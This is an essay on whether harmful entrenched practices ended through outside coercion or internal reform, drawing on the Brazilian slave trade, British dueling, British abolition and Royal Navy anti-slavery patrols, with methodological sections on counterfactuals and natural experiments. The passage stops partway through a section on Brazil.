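# External coercion and internal reform in ending entrenched practices

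## What counts as external coercion, and how can its share in a reform be judged?

Long-established harmful practices such as slavery, dueling and apartheid have ended in two broad ways. Either another society forced the change with warships, sanctions or an occupying army, or people inside the society turned against the practice and stopped it. Brazil closed its slave trade in 1850, after British warships had begun seizing slave ships inside Brazilian ports (Bethell, *Britain and Brazil (1808–1914)*). At about the same time, British gentlemen were giving up dueling without any threat from a foreign power. By 1861, England had gone almost ten years without a duel, according to Masterson's *Dueling, Conflicting Masculinities, and the Victorian Gentleman* (2017).

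The distinction between external coercion and internal reform matters for the long-term future because other countries can disrupt anyone's plans to control that future. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on the lasting effects of present choices, describes how a single dominant power with advanced AI could stop such interference. If societies have mostly needed outsiders to end their worst practices, the option value argument is weaker. That argument holds that preventing human extinction is good because it lets later, wiser people decide what to do with the future.

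### The terms

An entrenched practice is a harmful or unjust practice that law, custom or powerful interests have upheld for generations. The Brazilian slave trade had been legal for three centuries, and the planters who bought the slaves belonged to the country's dominant class. Dueling was illegal in Britain, but it persisted because gentlemen believed that a man had to defend his honor in person.

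Internal reform is change that comes mainly from people and institutions within the society that has the practice. It can involve a good deal of compulsion. Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, reports for February 1844 that after a Colonel Fawcett died in a duel, the government refused his widow a pension and replaced the surviving officer in his post. This pressure was internal because it came from the duelists' own government.

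External coercion is one society's use of force, occupation, colonial law, sanctions or threats to make another society change. The philosophical literature on coercion is mostly about individuals, but much of it also applies to societies. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, which separates it from persuasion and manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* draws a similar boundary and excludes mere disapproval.

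The Stanford entry also sets out the conditions for coercion that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1969. Somewhat simplified, P coerces Q into not doing A when P wants to keep Q from doing A and tells Q that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it. Q must find this credible and refrain from A, at least partly to avoid the consequence. The analysis fits the Brazilian case well enough, with the British government as P, the Brazilian government as Q and tolerating the slave trade as A. Historians have trouble with the condition about Q's reason, because the fact that Brazil stopped after Britain's threats does not by itself show that the threats were part of its reason.

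Nozick's conditions are too narrow for studying history. They exclude threats that fail, but measuring how often coercion works requires counting failures, so external coercion has to include attempts. His conditions also cover only threats, whereas J. R. Lucas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, had earlier included the direct use of force. The difference matters in practice. Capturing a slave ship at sea removes that ship without changing anyone's mind, so other ships can sail if the patrols stop. A threat to blockade a port works through a government's decision, which may last after the threat has gone.

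The two societies can be part of the same country. When federal troops policed the American South after the Civil War, the pressure came from outside Southern society. The federal government was the enforcer, meaning the power that compels compliance with a reform.

### Weak and strong pressure

The simplest way to rank the strength of outside pressure is by how much choice it leaves the target government. Example and shaming leave the most, because foreigners do no more than live without the practice themselves or condemn it. On the narrow definition this is pressure but not coercion. John Stuart Mill would have disagreed. He wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion" and thought that opinion could bind people as tightly as law if they depended on the good will of others, as some governments do.

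Britain also used bribes and treaties against the slave trade. In January 1815 it paid Portugal £300,000 for slave ships that its navy had seized illegally, and wrote off the unpaid three-quarters of a £600,000 loan. In the same month Portugal agreed to outlaw the slave trade north of the equator. Ten years later the British foreign secretary, George Canning, would recognize Brazil's independence only if Brazil promised to give up the trade. Whether that was an offer or a threat depends on what Brazil could otherwise have expected. It was an offer if Britain had no obligation to recognize Brazil, and a threat if a country that had in fact won its independence could normally count on recognition. Canning wrote that Brazil's anxiety for recognition put it "at our mercy", which sounds more like a threat.

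Sanctions cut off trade, loans or contact, but the target government can still accept the losses and keep the practice. Naval force can stop a traffic at sea or close a port but cannot reach inland plantations, so it works much better against a slave trade than against slavery. Under colonial law, outsiders write the statutes and run the courts, and no independent government remains to refuse, although the colonial state usually needs local people to report offenses and make arrests. An occupying army that has just defeated the old government can go further and replace both the constitution and the people in office.

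This ranks measures by how strongly they compel, not by their results. Strong measures can end in reversal, where a reform is undone after it has taken effect, and any measure can cause backlash, where support for a practice grows because somebody tried to suppress it. Backlash differs slightly from resentment of the outsider. In the late 1840s the British minister in Rio de Janeiro reported that all Brazilian parties were "alike in their hatred of us", but Brazilians could hate the British navy without increasing their support for the slave trade.

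### Why the categories mix

Very few reforms are purely external or purely internal. Outsiders generally need people inside the country to carry out a reform. British warships could seize ships in Brazilian harbors, but the Brazilian parliament passed the new law of September 1850, and provincial presidents, police chiefs and local magistrates enforced it. Bethell adds that Britain was pressing a Brazilian government that was, probably for the first time since independence, strong enough to override the slave owners. Other historians have attributed the end of the slave trade to fear of slave revolts or of yellow fever. Needell (2001), in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*, doubts those explanations and agrees with Bethell that British pressure was central, but gives more weight to Brazil's own leaders.

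Local reformers, people who work against a practice in their own society, also seek foreign support. Keck and Sikkink (1998), in *Activists beyond Borders*, studied networks of campaigners that operate across borders and concluded that they blur the boundary between domestic and international politics. They called one common pattern the boomerang, which E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarizes. When their own government blocks them, local activists turn to international organizations, which rally foreign governments or international institutions to press that government. The Brazilian abolitionist Joaquim Nabuco did something similar in the 1880s. On three visits to London, he gave information about Brazilian slavery to the British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society, whose secretary got it into *The Times*, which had considerable influence in Brazil.

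One can ask what would have happened without the external coercion, or without the internal pressure for reform, but not expect to assign each a percentage of the credit. If a reform needed both, nobody can say which contributed more, just as nobody can say which key did more to open a safe that requires two.

### Three tests

To judge the role of outsiders in a reform, it is more useful to ask three separate questions than to argue over who deserves the credit. The first is whether the pressure changed when the practice ended. If the practice was already dying out when the warships arrived, outsiders can be credited only with ending it sooner, though that may matter a great deal to the people who would otherwise have suffered in those years.

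It also matters whether behavior changed along with the law. Brazil had already banned the import of slaves in November 1831 to meet its treaty obligations to Britain. Brazilians describe that law as *para inglês ver*, "for the English to see". Traders defied it for almost twenty years, bringing in more than 750,000 slaves between 1831 and 1850.

Another test is whether the change lasted after the pressure stopped, though it can be hard to tell when that was. The last known attempt to land slaves in Brazil was in 1855, but the British Parliament did not repeal the Aberdeen Act, the 1845 statute under which the navy seized Brazilian slave ships, until 1869. Lord Palmerston, who had sent in the navy, argued in 1858 that Brazil would keep to its policy for as long as Britain held the act in reserve. The lack of known landing attempts between 1855 and 1869 is therefore weak evidence that the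 reform could have lasted without British pressure.

A reform can pass one of these tests and fail another. An occupying army might end a practice decades early, in fact as well as in law, but the old rulers might restore it the year after the army leaves.

### Judging what would have happened otherwise

Judging how much external coercion contributed to a reform depends on counterfactuals, or what would have happened without the pressure. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that where experiments are impossible, researchers can test whether one event caused another in only two ways. They can imagine the same case without the suspected cause, or look for real cases that resemble the first but lack the cause. Fearon explains this using degrees of freedom, the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one. One case and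 one suspected cause give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Researchers cannot draw a legitimate causal conclusion with negative degrees of freedom, so they have to add real or imagined cases.

In an invented kingdom, courts brand people who cannot pay their debts. Ten years ago they branded 1,000 people a year, and the number has since fallen by 60 each year to 400. A foreign fleet now threatens the main port, and the king bans branding the same week. If the fleet had not come and the decline had continued at the same pace, branding would have ended in the seventh year. On that assumption, the fleet brought the end forward by about seven years and spared 1,140 people.

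The weak point is the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued without the fleet. The last judges to give up branding might have been the most stubborn, and the number might have stayed at 100 a year for another century. In that case the fleet achieved far more. Or the judges may have been branding fewer people because they had heard about the fleet, in which case it also caused some of the earlier decline. Fearon does not claim to solve this problem, but he advises people who use counterfactuals to state them openly and make them as defensible as they can.

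### Selection effects

A selection effect distorts the evidence from real cases. Outsiders do not choose their targets at random, and targets can react before outsiders act, so the cases in which outsiders intervene differ from those in which they do not.

Suppose ten kingdoms brand their debtors, and a great power threatens each of them with a blockade. Six depend on its trade and give way at once. The other four refuse and are blockaded, and one of them gives in. The great power has got its way in seven cases out of ten, but a historian who studies only the blockades will find one success in four and judge them ineffective. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, makes this argument about economic sanctions. A government that would rather concede than endure sanctions has good reason to do so before they start, so threats alone should produce most of the successes. Drezner's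 statistical analysis strongly supported this, but it covered sanctions with economic or regulatory goals. A government may well find it easier to give up a tariff than a practice on which its ruling class depends, so threats against entrenched practices could have a much lower success rate.

Selection can also make coercion look more effective than it is. If a great power wants easy victories and sends its fleet only to kingdoms where the king already wants to abolish branding and needs an excuse, every expedition will succeed even though none was necessary.

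The usual statistical estimate of the fleet's effect is unbiased only if the causes a researcher has measured, such as the fleet's arrival, are unrelated on average to everything else that affects the outcome, such as the king's private wishes. Statisticians write this condition as E(*X*′*e*) = 0, where *X* stands for the measured causes and *e* for everything else. Fearon shows that the condition amounts to a claim that the unmeasured causes would not have differed systematically if the fleet had gone to different kingdoms, so even a researcher who compares only real cases relies on a counterfactual.

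### Natural experiments

Medical trials assign the drug at random so that unmeasured causes don't bias the comparison. Nobody assigns naval blockades at random, but researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, a historical event that changed some places and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) describes a well-known example from economics. When New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, David Card and Alan Krueger compared its fast-food restaurants with those in neighboring eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage had not risen. The Pennsylvania restaurants served as the control group, standing in for New Jersey without the increase.

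Suppose that diplomats who have never visited the debtors' region draw a frontier along a river. Thirty villages on one bank fall under a foreign power that bans branding, while thirty similar villages on the other bank stay outside its rule. Twenty years later, 12 of the villages under foreign rule (40 percent) still brand debtors, compared with 24 of those outside it (80 percent). Because the river, not the villagers' opinions, determined which villages came under foreign rule, it is reasonable to credit that rule with the 40-point difference.

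Suppose also that the foreign officials reached only 20 of their 30 villages. The 40-point effect is then an average that includes ten villages the ban never reached. Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens worked out how to handle this. Their method divides the overall effect by how much the event changed people's exposure to the policy, here two-thirds. Forty points divided by two-thirds is 60 points, which is the effect of actual enforcement, provided the frontier affected the villages only through the officials.

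The 60-point figure applies only to villages where officials enforced the ban because of where the frontier ran. Mountain villages that no official could have reached might have reacted differently. The comparison is also unreliable if what happens on one bank affects the other. For example, if creditors rowed their debtors across the river to have them branded, the ban would seem to have prevented some brandings that it had only moved.

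## How do societies end a practice when no outsider forces them?

Britain gave up dueling without a foreign threat. Parliament also faced none when it abolished the country's own slave trade in 1807 and slavery in its colonies in 1833. The arguments against dueling and slavery had been familiar for generations, so a good explanation has to account for why they started to matter when they did.

### How a duel worked

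At about five in the morning on 1 July 1843, Lieutenant Colonel David Fawcett and his brother-in-law, Lieutenant Alexander Munro, fought a duel in a field near Camden Town in London. Fawcett had just come home from the war in China. According to The Spectator, the two had quarreled the night before over family property. Munro said something offensive, and Fawcett ordered Munro's carriage. Munro went back to his barracks and sent another lieutenant with a challenge. Each man brought a companion, called a second, and a surgeon also attended. Munro's bullet broke one of Fawcett's ribs, passed through his right lung and lodged in his spine. Fawcett told the policeman who found him that it was an accident, and died two days later.

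A customary code, which some enthusiasts wrote down, set which insults called for a challenge, who could send one and how the parties should fight. Only social equals could duel. A challenge confirmed that the challenger considered the other man his equal, and a gentleman ignored one from anybody lower (Library of Congress, 2016). The result of a duel did not show who had been in the right.

### Why the law failed

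The Catholic Church's Council of Trent condemned dueling in 1563. Francis Bacon, as attorney general, prosecuted duelists in 1614. English law treated killing a man in a duel as murder, and the army's Articles of War threatened dismissal for any officer who sent a challenge or reproached a colleague for refusing one. The Articles also stated that refusing a challenge brought no disgrace.

According to Hansard, Captain Bernal told the House of Commons in March 1844 that the army's rule against duelling was "a dead letter". He admitted that he had helped drive an officer out of his regiment for refusing to fight after an insult. Sir Henry Hardinge, the Secretary at War, answered that no court-martial with the Articles of War in front of it could convict a man for obeying them. But he conceded that brother officers might shun a man who was slow to resent an insult, and so force him to leave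 the regiment. An officer could therefore expect his friends to punish him for refusing a duel, and could reasonably hope to escape prosecution if he fought.

Political leaders had followed the same dueling code. Bernal read out a letter, delivered by Hardinge, that the Duke of Wellington had written while prime minister to demand the satisfaction that "a Gentleman never refuses to give". Lord Howick, a former Secretary at War, thought the law was self-defeating in nine cases out of ten because few people felt that a duelist deserved to hang as a murderer. He wanted a milder penalty that courts would actually impose.

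### Two explanations of the duel

The economists Allen and Reed (2006) argue in *The Duel of Honor* that dueling was a screening device, a test that revealed a man's social capital when others could not observe it directly. Social capital here means his investment in the relationships on which political dealings depended. A patron handing out offices wanted men he could trust, and a man with valuable connections had more to lose from disgrace.

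A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the test could work. Suppose a gentleman values his life at 1,000 and a duel carries a 5 percent risk of death, so his expected loss from fighting is 50. If his connections are worth 100 to him, he will fight to keep them. If they are worth only 20, he will refuse, and everyone will learn how little he values them. At a 1 percent risk the expected loss is 10 and both kinds of men fight, while at 15 percent it is 150 and both refuse. The duel distinguishes the two only if the risk is between 2 and 10 percent.

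The model explains why winning a duel did not matter much, since the test was whether a man turned up. It also explains why a trivial insult was as good a reason to duel as a serious one. The model implies that dueling should die out when connections stop being the way to get ahead, for instance because the state starts choosing officials by examination.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives honor a larger role. In *The Life of Honor* (2012), a lecture on the themes of his book *The Honor Code*, he points out that critics had called the duel un-Christian, illegal and irrational for centuries without stopping it. In his account, it ended when the meaning of honor changed. Businessmen and professional officials were displacing the aristocracy, and many of them disliked the duel as an aristocratic pretension. Cardinal Newman could write in 1852 that a gentleman was almost by definition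 "one who never inflicts pain". Lower-ranking men had also begun to duel, so it no longer marked high rank. Bacon had predicted in 1614 that men of quality would give up dueling once barber-surgeons and butchers took it up. In 1859 the politician Richard Cobden recalled that duels became infamous among the upper classes once some linen drapers' assistants started fighting them.

Allen and Reed agree with Appiah that aristocrats were losing their hold on public life, but they disagree about how this affected the individual gentleman. In Allen and Reed's model, he stops fighting because his standing is no longer worth the risk. In Appiah's account, he may care about his standing as much as ever, but a duel now damages it.

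### Britain in the 1840s

The government's response to Fawcett's death was weaker than its later reputation suggests. It refused his widow a pension, but Hardinge told the Commons that he had acted on the special circumstances of the case, not on a general rule. The insult was trivial and the men were brothers-in-law. In an earlier case, the government had granted a pension because the dead officer had been forced to fight. Hardinge was judging whether the duel had been justifiable, much as a duelist would have. The Spectator's *A Law Impossible to Obey* mocked ministers for trying to "discourage" dueling without claiming to abolish it.

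A stronger measure followed within weeks. The *Letter from Sir Henry Hardinge to Prince Albert*, dated 19 March 1844, refers to three new Articles of War. The amended Articles again threatened duelists with dismissal, but they also declared that honorable men apologized for insults and accepted apologies. The army was trying to change what honor required, which is close to what Appiah describes. The Association for the Discouragement of Duelling, which drew on much the same elite as the duelists, was working toward the same change.

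The new Articles most likely sped up a decline in dueling that was already under way, particularly in the army, where a colonel could now tell an angry subaltern that an apology settled the matter. They were probably not the main cause, since some newspapers were already calling duelists extinct in 1844 and the old Articles had achieved very little with similar threats.

The last duel between Englishmen in England took place in 1852 over an election in Canterbury. The two politicians and their seconds had to share the only cab at the station, and *The Times* made fun of them. In an interview with Big Think, Appiah described this kind of ridicule as part of the change in ideas about honor that ended dueling.

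The 1862 court-martial of Captain Arthur Robertson counts against the idea that gentlemen stopped dueling because reputation had lost its value. A man had called Robertson a blackguard in the entrance hall of a London club and threatened to horsewhip him. Robertson did not challenge him, and his fellow officers tried to force him out of the regiment. He was acquitted after a 28-day trial, with a good deal of public sympathy. Officers clearly still cared a great deal about reputation, but Robertson's regiment had not accepted the new kind of honor almost twenty years after the Articles changed. Some newspapers openly said they missed the duel, yet it did not come back, so the reform lasted even though not everyone believed in it.

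A reviewer published by the Carnegie Council objects that Appiah too often reduces honor to a quest for reputation and says little about the self-respect that comes from living up to a code. If the reviewer is right, honor will support reform only when the people whose opinion counts happen to favor it. A more favorable review in the New York Review of Books treats changes in social class as decisive. On that reading, the change began with social class and reached individual gentlemen through the shift in honor.

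### Germany and the American South

Germany is hard to fit into either explanation. Ute Frevert's *Men of Honour* traces how dueling survived there until the First World War among officers, students and university-educated men. Middle-class Germans took it up because it showed that they belonged to the elite. By Bacon's reasoning, their adoption of the duel should have ruined it, as the drapers' assistants supposedly did in England, but in Germany it added participants. Perhaps the difference was how far down the social scale the practice spread, since a lawyer with a reserve commission did not embarrass a Prussian officer as a shop assistant embarrassed an English lord.

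The screening model also fits Prussia poorly, because Prussia had chosen its higher officials by examination since the eighteenth century. Its defenders could reply that officers still voted on whom to admit to their corps, so connections continued to matter where dueling was strongest.

Germany had also tried the remedies British reformers recommended. Howick wanted a milder penalty, and German law punished duelists with fortress confinement, which carried no dishonor. Prince Albert favored military courts of honor on the Prussian model, but the Prussian courts had not stopped officers from dueling. Neither remedy seems to work while a man who refuses a challenge still loses his place among his peers.

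Dueling faded in the American South after the Confederacy lost the Civil War. Before the war, John Lyde Wilson, a former governor of South Carolina, had written in his dueling code (reproduced by Louisiana Tech University) that criticizing duels was a waste of time wherever public opinion "not only authorizes, but enjoins resistance". Defeat ruined many of the planters whose opinion Wilson had in mind. But the Union did not fight the war to stop dueling, so this does not meet Nozick's condition for coercion, that the coercer wants to prevent the act in question. Dueling also had not ended by the time federal troops left. In 1880, three years after Reconstruction ended, Colonel Cash killed Colonel Shannon in a duel in South Carolina, and the state's own legislature then tightened the law.

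The South is better described as a case where outside force destroyed the setting in which dueling took place, without being aimed at dueling. Germany may be another, since its imperial officer corps did not survive the defeat of 1918. Of the three, that leaves only Britain as a clear example of internal reform, so dueling is weaker evidence that societies correct themselves than it first appears.

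### The abolition of the British slave trade

Unlike dueling, which killed the men who practiced it, the slave trade had victims who were thousands of miles from Parliament and had no vote. The trade was also flourishing. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Kaufmann and Pape use these figures in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* to reject an older theory that Britain abandoned slavery because it was no longer profitable.

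Most Britons had long thought slavery immoral, but there was no significant support for acting against it before the 1780s. In 1787 campaigners founded a London committee to coordinate local groups. They sent Parliament 102 petitions in 1788 and 519 more in 1791–92. The second wave had about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men and more than the number of people who had elected Parliament. The Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the House of Lords shelved the bill.

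The French Revolution then frightened conservatives into resisting reform of any kind, and the French revolutionary government's abolition of slavery strengthened their resistance. Bills to abolish the slave trade failed narrowly in the Commons several times between 1795 and 1805. By 1806 the danger of revolution had receded, Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies, and a new British coalition government wanted to abolish the trade. Parliament banned the trade to captured French colonies that year and the whole British trade in 1807.

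### The end of colonial slavery

Campaigners had expected that planters who could not buy new slaves would treat the ones they had better. The planters did not, and in 1823 a second campaign began, against slavery itself. By 1831 the national Anti-Slavery Society had 1,300 local societies. At the end of that year enslaved people in Jamaica revolted. Planter-led militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted much of the British public.

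The Reform Act of 1832 then changed who could vote, which helped the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. Dissenters supplied most of the movement's money and organization, and they now made up about 21 percent of the electorate. Between 140 and 200 of the candidates elected in 1832 had pledged to support emancipation. When the new Parliament still moved slowly, campaigners delivered 5,020 petitions with almost 1.5 million signatures, nearly twice the number of voters.

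Parliament passed emancipation in 1833 and voted £20 million in compensation to the slaveholders. Most abolitionists objected to the compensation because they denied that anybody could own a person, but the upper-class majority in Parliament did not want to set a precedent against private property. The act also kept former slaves working for their old masters as "apprentices" for several years. Another round of petitions forced the government to end apprenticeship in 1838.

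This was internal reform for Britain, but by the definition used so far it was external coercion for Jamaica. A legislature across the ocean, in which the colony's planters had no seats of their own, was changing Jamaican society by law. Only the act of 1807, which barred Britain's own ships from the slave trade, is a simple case of a society restraining itself.

### The saintly logroll

Kaufmann and Pape's explanation has two parts. The first is that abolitionists were willing to pay so much because they saw ending slavery as part of a program for reforming England. Dissenters had to pay tithes to the established church and could not attend the universities. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the church hierarchy as a single corrupt establishment. The church owned two slave plantations in Barbados. Many Dissenters also believed that God punished nations. In 1807 the abolitionist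 James Stephen told readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the cause of God's anger with Britain. People who thought the nation's survival depended on abolition would accept more expensive sugar.

The other part explains how a minority won. The abolitionists in Parliament, known as the "Saints", numbered only about thirty in the Commons before 1807. In an ordinary logroll, politicians trade votes on each other's favorite bills, but the Saints agreed on little except slavery, so they had no votes to trade. A party that backed them had to accept the cost of abolition in return for some of their popularity. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll". They expect one when rulers feel insecure, when associating with the Saints makes those rulers look more legitimate, and when the Saints can plausibly work with more than one party. Conservatives found abolition easier to concede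 in 1807 than a wider franchise, because most of abolition's effects would fall overseas.

The paper acknowledges that its theory was built from a single case, which cannot show how widely the theory applies.

The failed bills of the 1790s fit poorly with the theory that rulers who fear losing power are readier to bargain. In 1793 fear of revolution made conservatives refuse abolition, which passed only after the fear had eased. In 1832, however, fear of unrest helped push reform through. Kaufmann and Pape can reply that years of wartime repression had left the government of 1806 in greater need of popularity. That may be true, but if insecurity can explain both refusal and reform, they need to specify in advance which kind leads to concessions.

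The historian Christopher Leslie Brown puts more weight on the American Revolution. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital*, he says that slavery had benefited nearly everyone in the empire except the slaves, so nobody in power had a reason to raise the subject. It became a political issue when the colonists and the British began using it against each other, with the colonists blaming British slave merchants and the British blaming American planters. This explains the timing better than religious belief alone, since Dissenters had been reading the Bible long before 1787. Kaufmann and Pape also give the war a role, but mainly because the loss of the colonies looked like divine punishment.

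Brown also thinks that almost all the abolitionists had another purpose that mattered to them at least as much as ending slavery, and that this did not make them insincere. Thomas Clarkson, one of the movement's leaders, wanted to make a name for himself and was also horrified by the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape's contrast between concern for foreigners and concern for England may therefore be too sharp. Someone who joined the movement because of England's sins could have stayed in it because of what he had learned about slave ships.

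Appiah argues that pride in labor also motivated British workers, who disliked slavery because it associated work with a dishonored class of people. But his evidence is mostly about the American Civil War, when working-class opinion helped keep Britain from backing the South. In the early 1830s, working-class radicals were the weakest part of the antislavery coalition, and their leaders accused middle-class abolitionists of caring more about Caribbean slaves than about exploited workers at home.

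Kaufmann and Pape probably give the slaves too little credit. They treat the Jamaican revolt mainly as an event that made planters look bad in Britain. But abolitionists were also warning Parliament in 1832 that keeping slavery would lead to civil war in the colonies. The revolt made that warning believable and showed that slaves, who had no votes, could still make slavery more expensive to defend.

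### What the two cases share

In both cases reformers already had the arguments and needed a reason to act on them. Brown compares slavery to eating meat, which he thinks most people know is cruel but keep doing because it is normal. People in Britain often acted because of a dispute that concerned them more directly. New Humanist describes the attack on dueling as part of a wider campaign against aristocracy, and Dissenters attacked slavery partly for the same reason.

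The main difference is that duelists risked their own lives. Many would have been glad to stop if they could do so without disgrace. Each gentleman who refused a challenge made it a little less likely that the next would be disgraced for refusing. Once enough had refused, hardly anyone stood to gain from reviving the custom.

Slaveholders had no such reason to stop. A planter who freed his slaves lost money whether or not his neighbors freed theirs, and ridicule and a new idea of honor could not have changed that. Ending slavery took £20 million in compensation, voters with their own reasons to care, and a Parliament in which the planters' allies were a small minority. If the Dissenters had worried less about England's sins, the planters would have had little reason to give up slavery except the fear of another revolt.

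## Did the Royal Navy end the Atlantic slave trade?

The act of 1807 barred British ships from the slave trade, but not those of other countries. For the next sixty years the Royal Navy tried to stop the others. It captured about 1,600 ships and freed at least 150,000 people, yet Kaufmann and Pape estimate that traders still shipped an average of 525,000 slaves a decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. The trade ended only when its last two large markets closed, Brazil in the early 1850s and Cuba in 1867. The navy's share of the credit therefore depends mostly on how far British force caused those closures.

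### How the patrols worked

During the Napoleonic Wars, British captains could search and seize enemy ships, including slave ships, under the law of war. They lost that right when peace came. At the Congress of Vienna, the European powers condemned the slave trade but made no binding commitments. The British government tried to keep searching foreign slave ships until 1817, when a British judge, Sir William Scott, ruled in the *Le Louis* case that no country had a right to search another's ships in peacetime. As *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) recounts, he refused to let Britain free Africa by "trampling on the independence of other states in Europe".

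The navy now needed a treaty with each country whose ships it wanted to stop. Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands signed in 1817 and 1818, although Portugal allowed searches only north of the equator, which left its main route to Brazil open. The treaties also set up Courts of Mixed Commission, with judges from both countries. A captain who seized a slave ship had it sailed to the nearest court with the captives still on board. According to the University of Kent, the court decided whether the capture was lawful and what would happen to the ship and the people on it. The verdict could depend on whether the judge was British or Brazilian.

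The rules of evidence also helped the traders. At first a naval captain generally had to find slaves on board before he could seize a ship, so one waiting to load off an African river could sail away even if its hold was full of shackles. The rule also endangered captives, because a slave ship's captain could try to destroy the evidence by throwing them overboard. British sailors earned a bounty for each captive, which gave them a reason to let a ship load before they seized it. Britain later added "equipment articles" to its treaties and laws, which allowed the navy to seize a ship fitted out for slaving, for instance with spare planks for a second deck or far more water than its crew could drink.

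The traders' simplest defense was to change flags. A trader with several sets of papers could show whichever one the approaching warship's officers had no right to question. The United States would not let British officers search American ships. It had banned slave imports in 1808, but until 1862 it did almost nothing to stop slave traders from using its flag. France agreed to mutual searches in 1831 but, after years of popular anger, made Britain suspend the agreement in 1845.

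In 1839 Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, gave up seeking Portugal's consent and asked Parliament to let the navy seize Portuguese slave ships, including empty ones equipped for the trade, and bring them before British courts. The House of Lords at first rejected the bill, and the Duke of Wellington cited the *Le Louis* ruling against it, but it became law that year. Britain used the same method against Brazil six years later.

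### How much of the trade the patrols stopped

In the 1790s traders brought about 771,000 slaves to the West Indies, the United States and Brazil, roughly half of them in British ships. If nobody had replaced the British after 1807, the remaining traders would have brought about 370,000 a decade. The actual average was 525,000, which suggests that other countries' traders took over a substantial part of the British trade.

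*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* repeats an older estimate that the navy stopped about 10 percent of the traffic. The share of people it freed was smaller. The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* gives figures of nearly 200,000 people released and 3.2 million taken from West Africa between 1808 and 1863, which works out to about 6 percent. Using the more common figure of 150,000 released, the share is under 5 percent. The 3.2 million total also suggests that Kaufmann and Pape's average of 525,000 people a decade is too low, since that comes to only 2.1 million over the forty years when the trade was busiest.

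Counting captures could understate the effect of the patrols if the risk of capture kept other ships at home. But the risk had to be high to deter them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a voyage costs £5,000 to fit out and brings in £15,000 if it succeeds. If the navy catches one ship in ten, the average voyage still brings in £13,500. The navy would have to catch two in three before the average voyage stopped making a profit.

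*The Long Campaign* (2025), by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, uses new archival data to measure the effect of the Royal Navy's patrols. It distinguishes enforcement at sea, which made slaves harder to supply, from changes in the countries that bought them. According to a summary by Marginal Revolution, *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the patrols reduced the trade modestly at best, even though more than 14 percent of the navy's fleet was on anti-slavery duty at the peak around 1850. The large drop came with Brazil's 1850 law against the trade. By then, nearly 80 percent of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags. The historian Alan Lester reports that David Eltis, a leading scholar of the trade, also concluded that the squadron off West Africa achieved little before 1850 and later succeeded only because Brazil and Cuba withdrew.

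Kaufmann and Pape nevertheless credit "direct British efforts" with eliminating about 80 percent of the slave trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest. This contradicts Gwee and Tan less than it seems to. The 80 percent includes the effect of the Brazilian and Cuban bans, not just captures by patrols. Kaufmann and Pape count the bans as British achievements because both governments acted under British coercion. Gwee and Tan also think that British pressure helped bring about the Brazilian law, but they do not attribute the law's effect to the patrols themselves.

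### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape call the campaign the most expensive international moral action in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss (Kaufmann and Pape) | Percent of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Britain's own slave trade and the goods it sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to Britain's Caribbean colonies | 0.54 |
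| Dearer sugar in British shops | 0.24 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09 |
| Customs revenue no longer collected | 0.08 |
| Suppression effort (diplomacy, courts and the navy) | 0.05 |
| Stated total | 1.78 |

The items add up to 1.95. The stated total is lower by 0.17, which is the figure for exports to West Africa, so it probably leaves that line out. Kaufmann and Pape may have wanted to avoid double counting, since British exports to West Africa included goods that traders exchanged for slaves.

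With either total, the suppression effort accounts for less than 3 percent of the cost. About three-quarters of the stated total is business that Britain lost in the slave trade, in exports to its own sugar colonies and in carrying their sugar. Britain would have lost nearly all of this business by banning its own slave trade and freeing its own slaves, even if it had never sent out a patrol, so internal reform cost it far more than coercing other countries did.

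Public debate in Britain has often confused the cost of the West Africa Squadron with the total cost of suppressing the slave trade. Lester criticizes a claim by campaigners for a naval memorial that the squadron alone took 2 percent of national income and half the naval budget. The Conversation also gives the figure of half of naval spending. That share is hard to believe because, by Eltis's count, anti-slavery work took about 15 percent of British warships and nearly 10 percent of naval manpower at its height in the mid-1840s.

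About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, most of them from disease, according to Kaufmann and Pape. Their figure includes soldiers and officials in West Africa. For the West Africa Squadron alone, Full Fact's *Royal Navy sailors died while preventing the slave trade* estimates about 2,000 deaths from all causes between 1825 and 1865. The searches led to war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853, and they soured relations with France for several years. The table does not include these risks, although a war with any of those countries would have cost far more than the patrols did.

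### Brazil from the treaty of 1826 to the law of 1850

In return for British recognition, Brazil signed a treaty in 1826 that committed it to outlaw the slave trade. Under the first article, Brazilians who took part after the deadline would be treated as pirates. Brazil passed a law against the trade in 1831, but traders and officials ignored it. European demand for coffee, sugar and cotton was booming in the later 1830s, and Brazilian planters wanted more slaves than ever.

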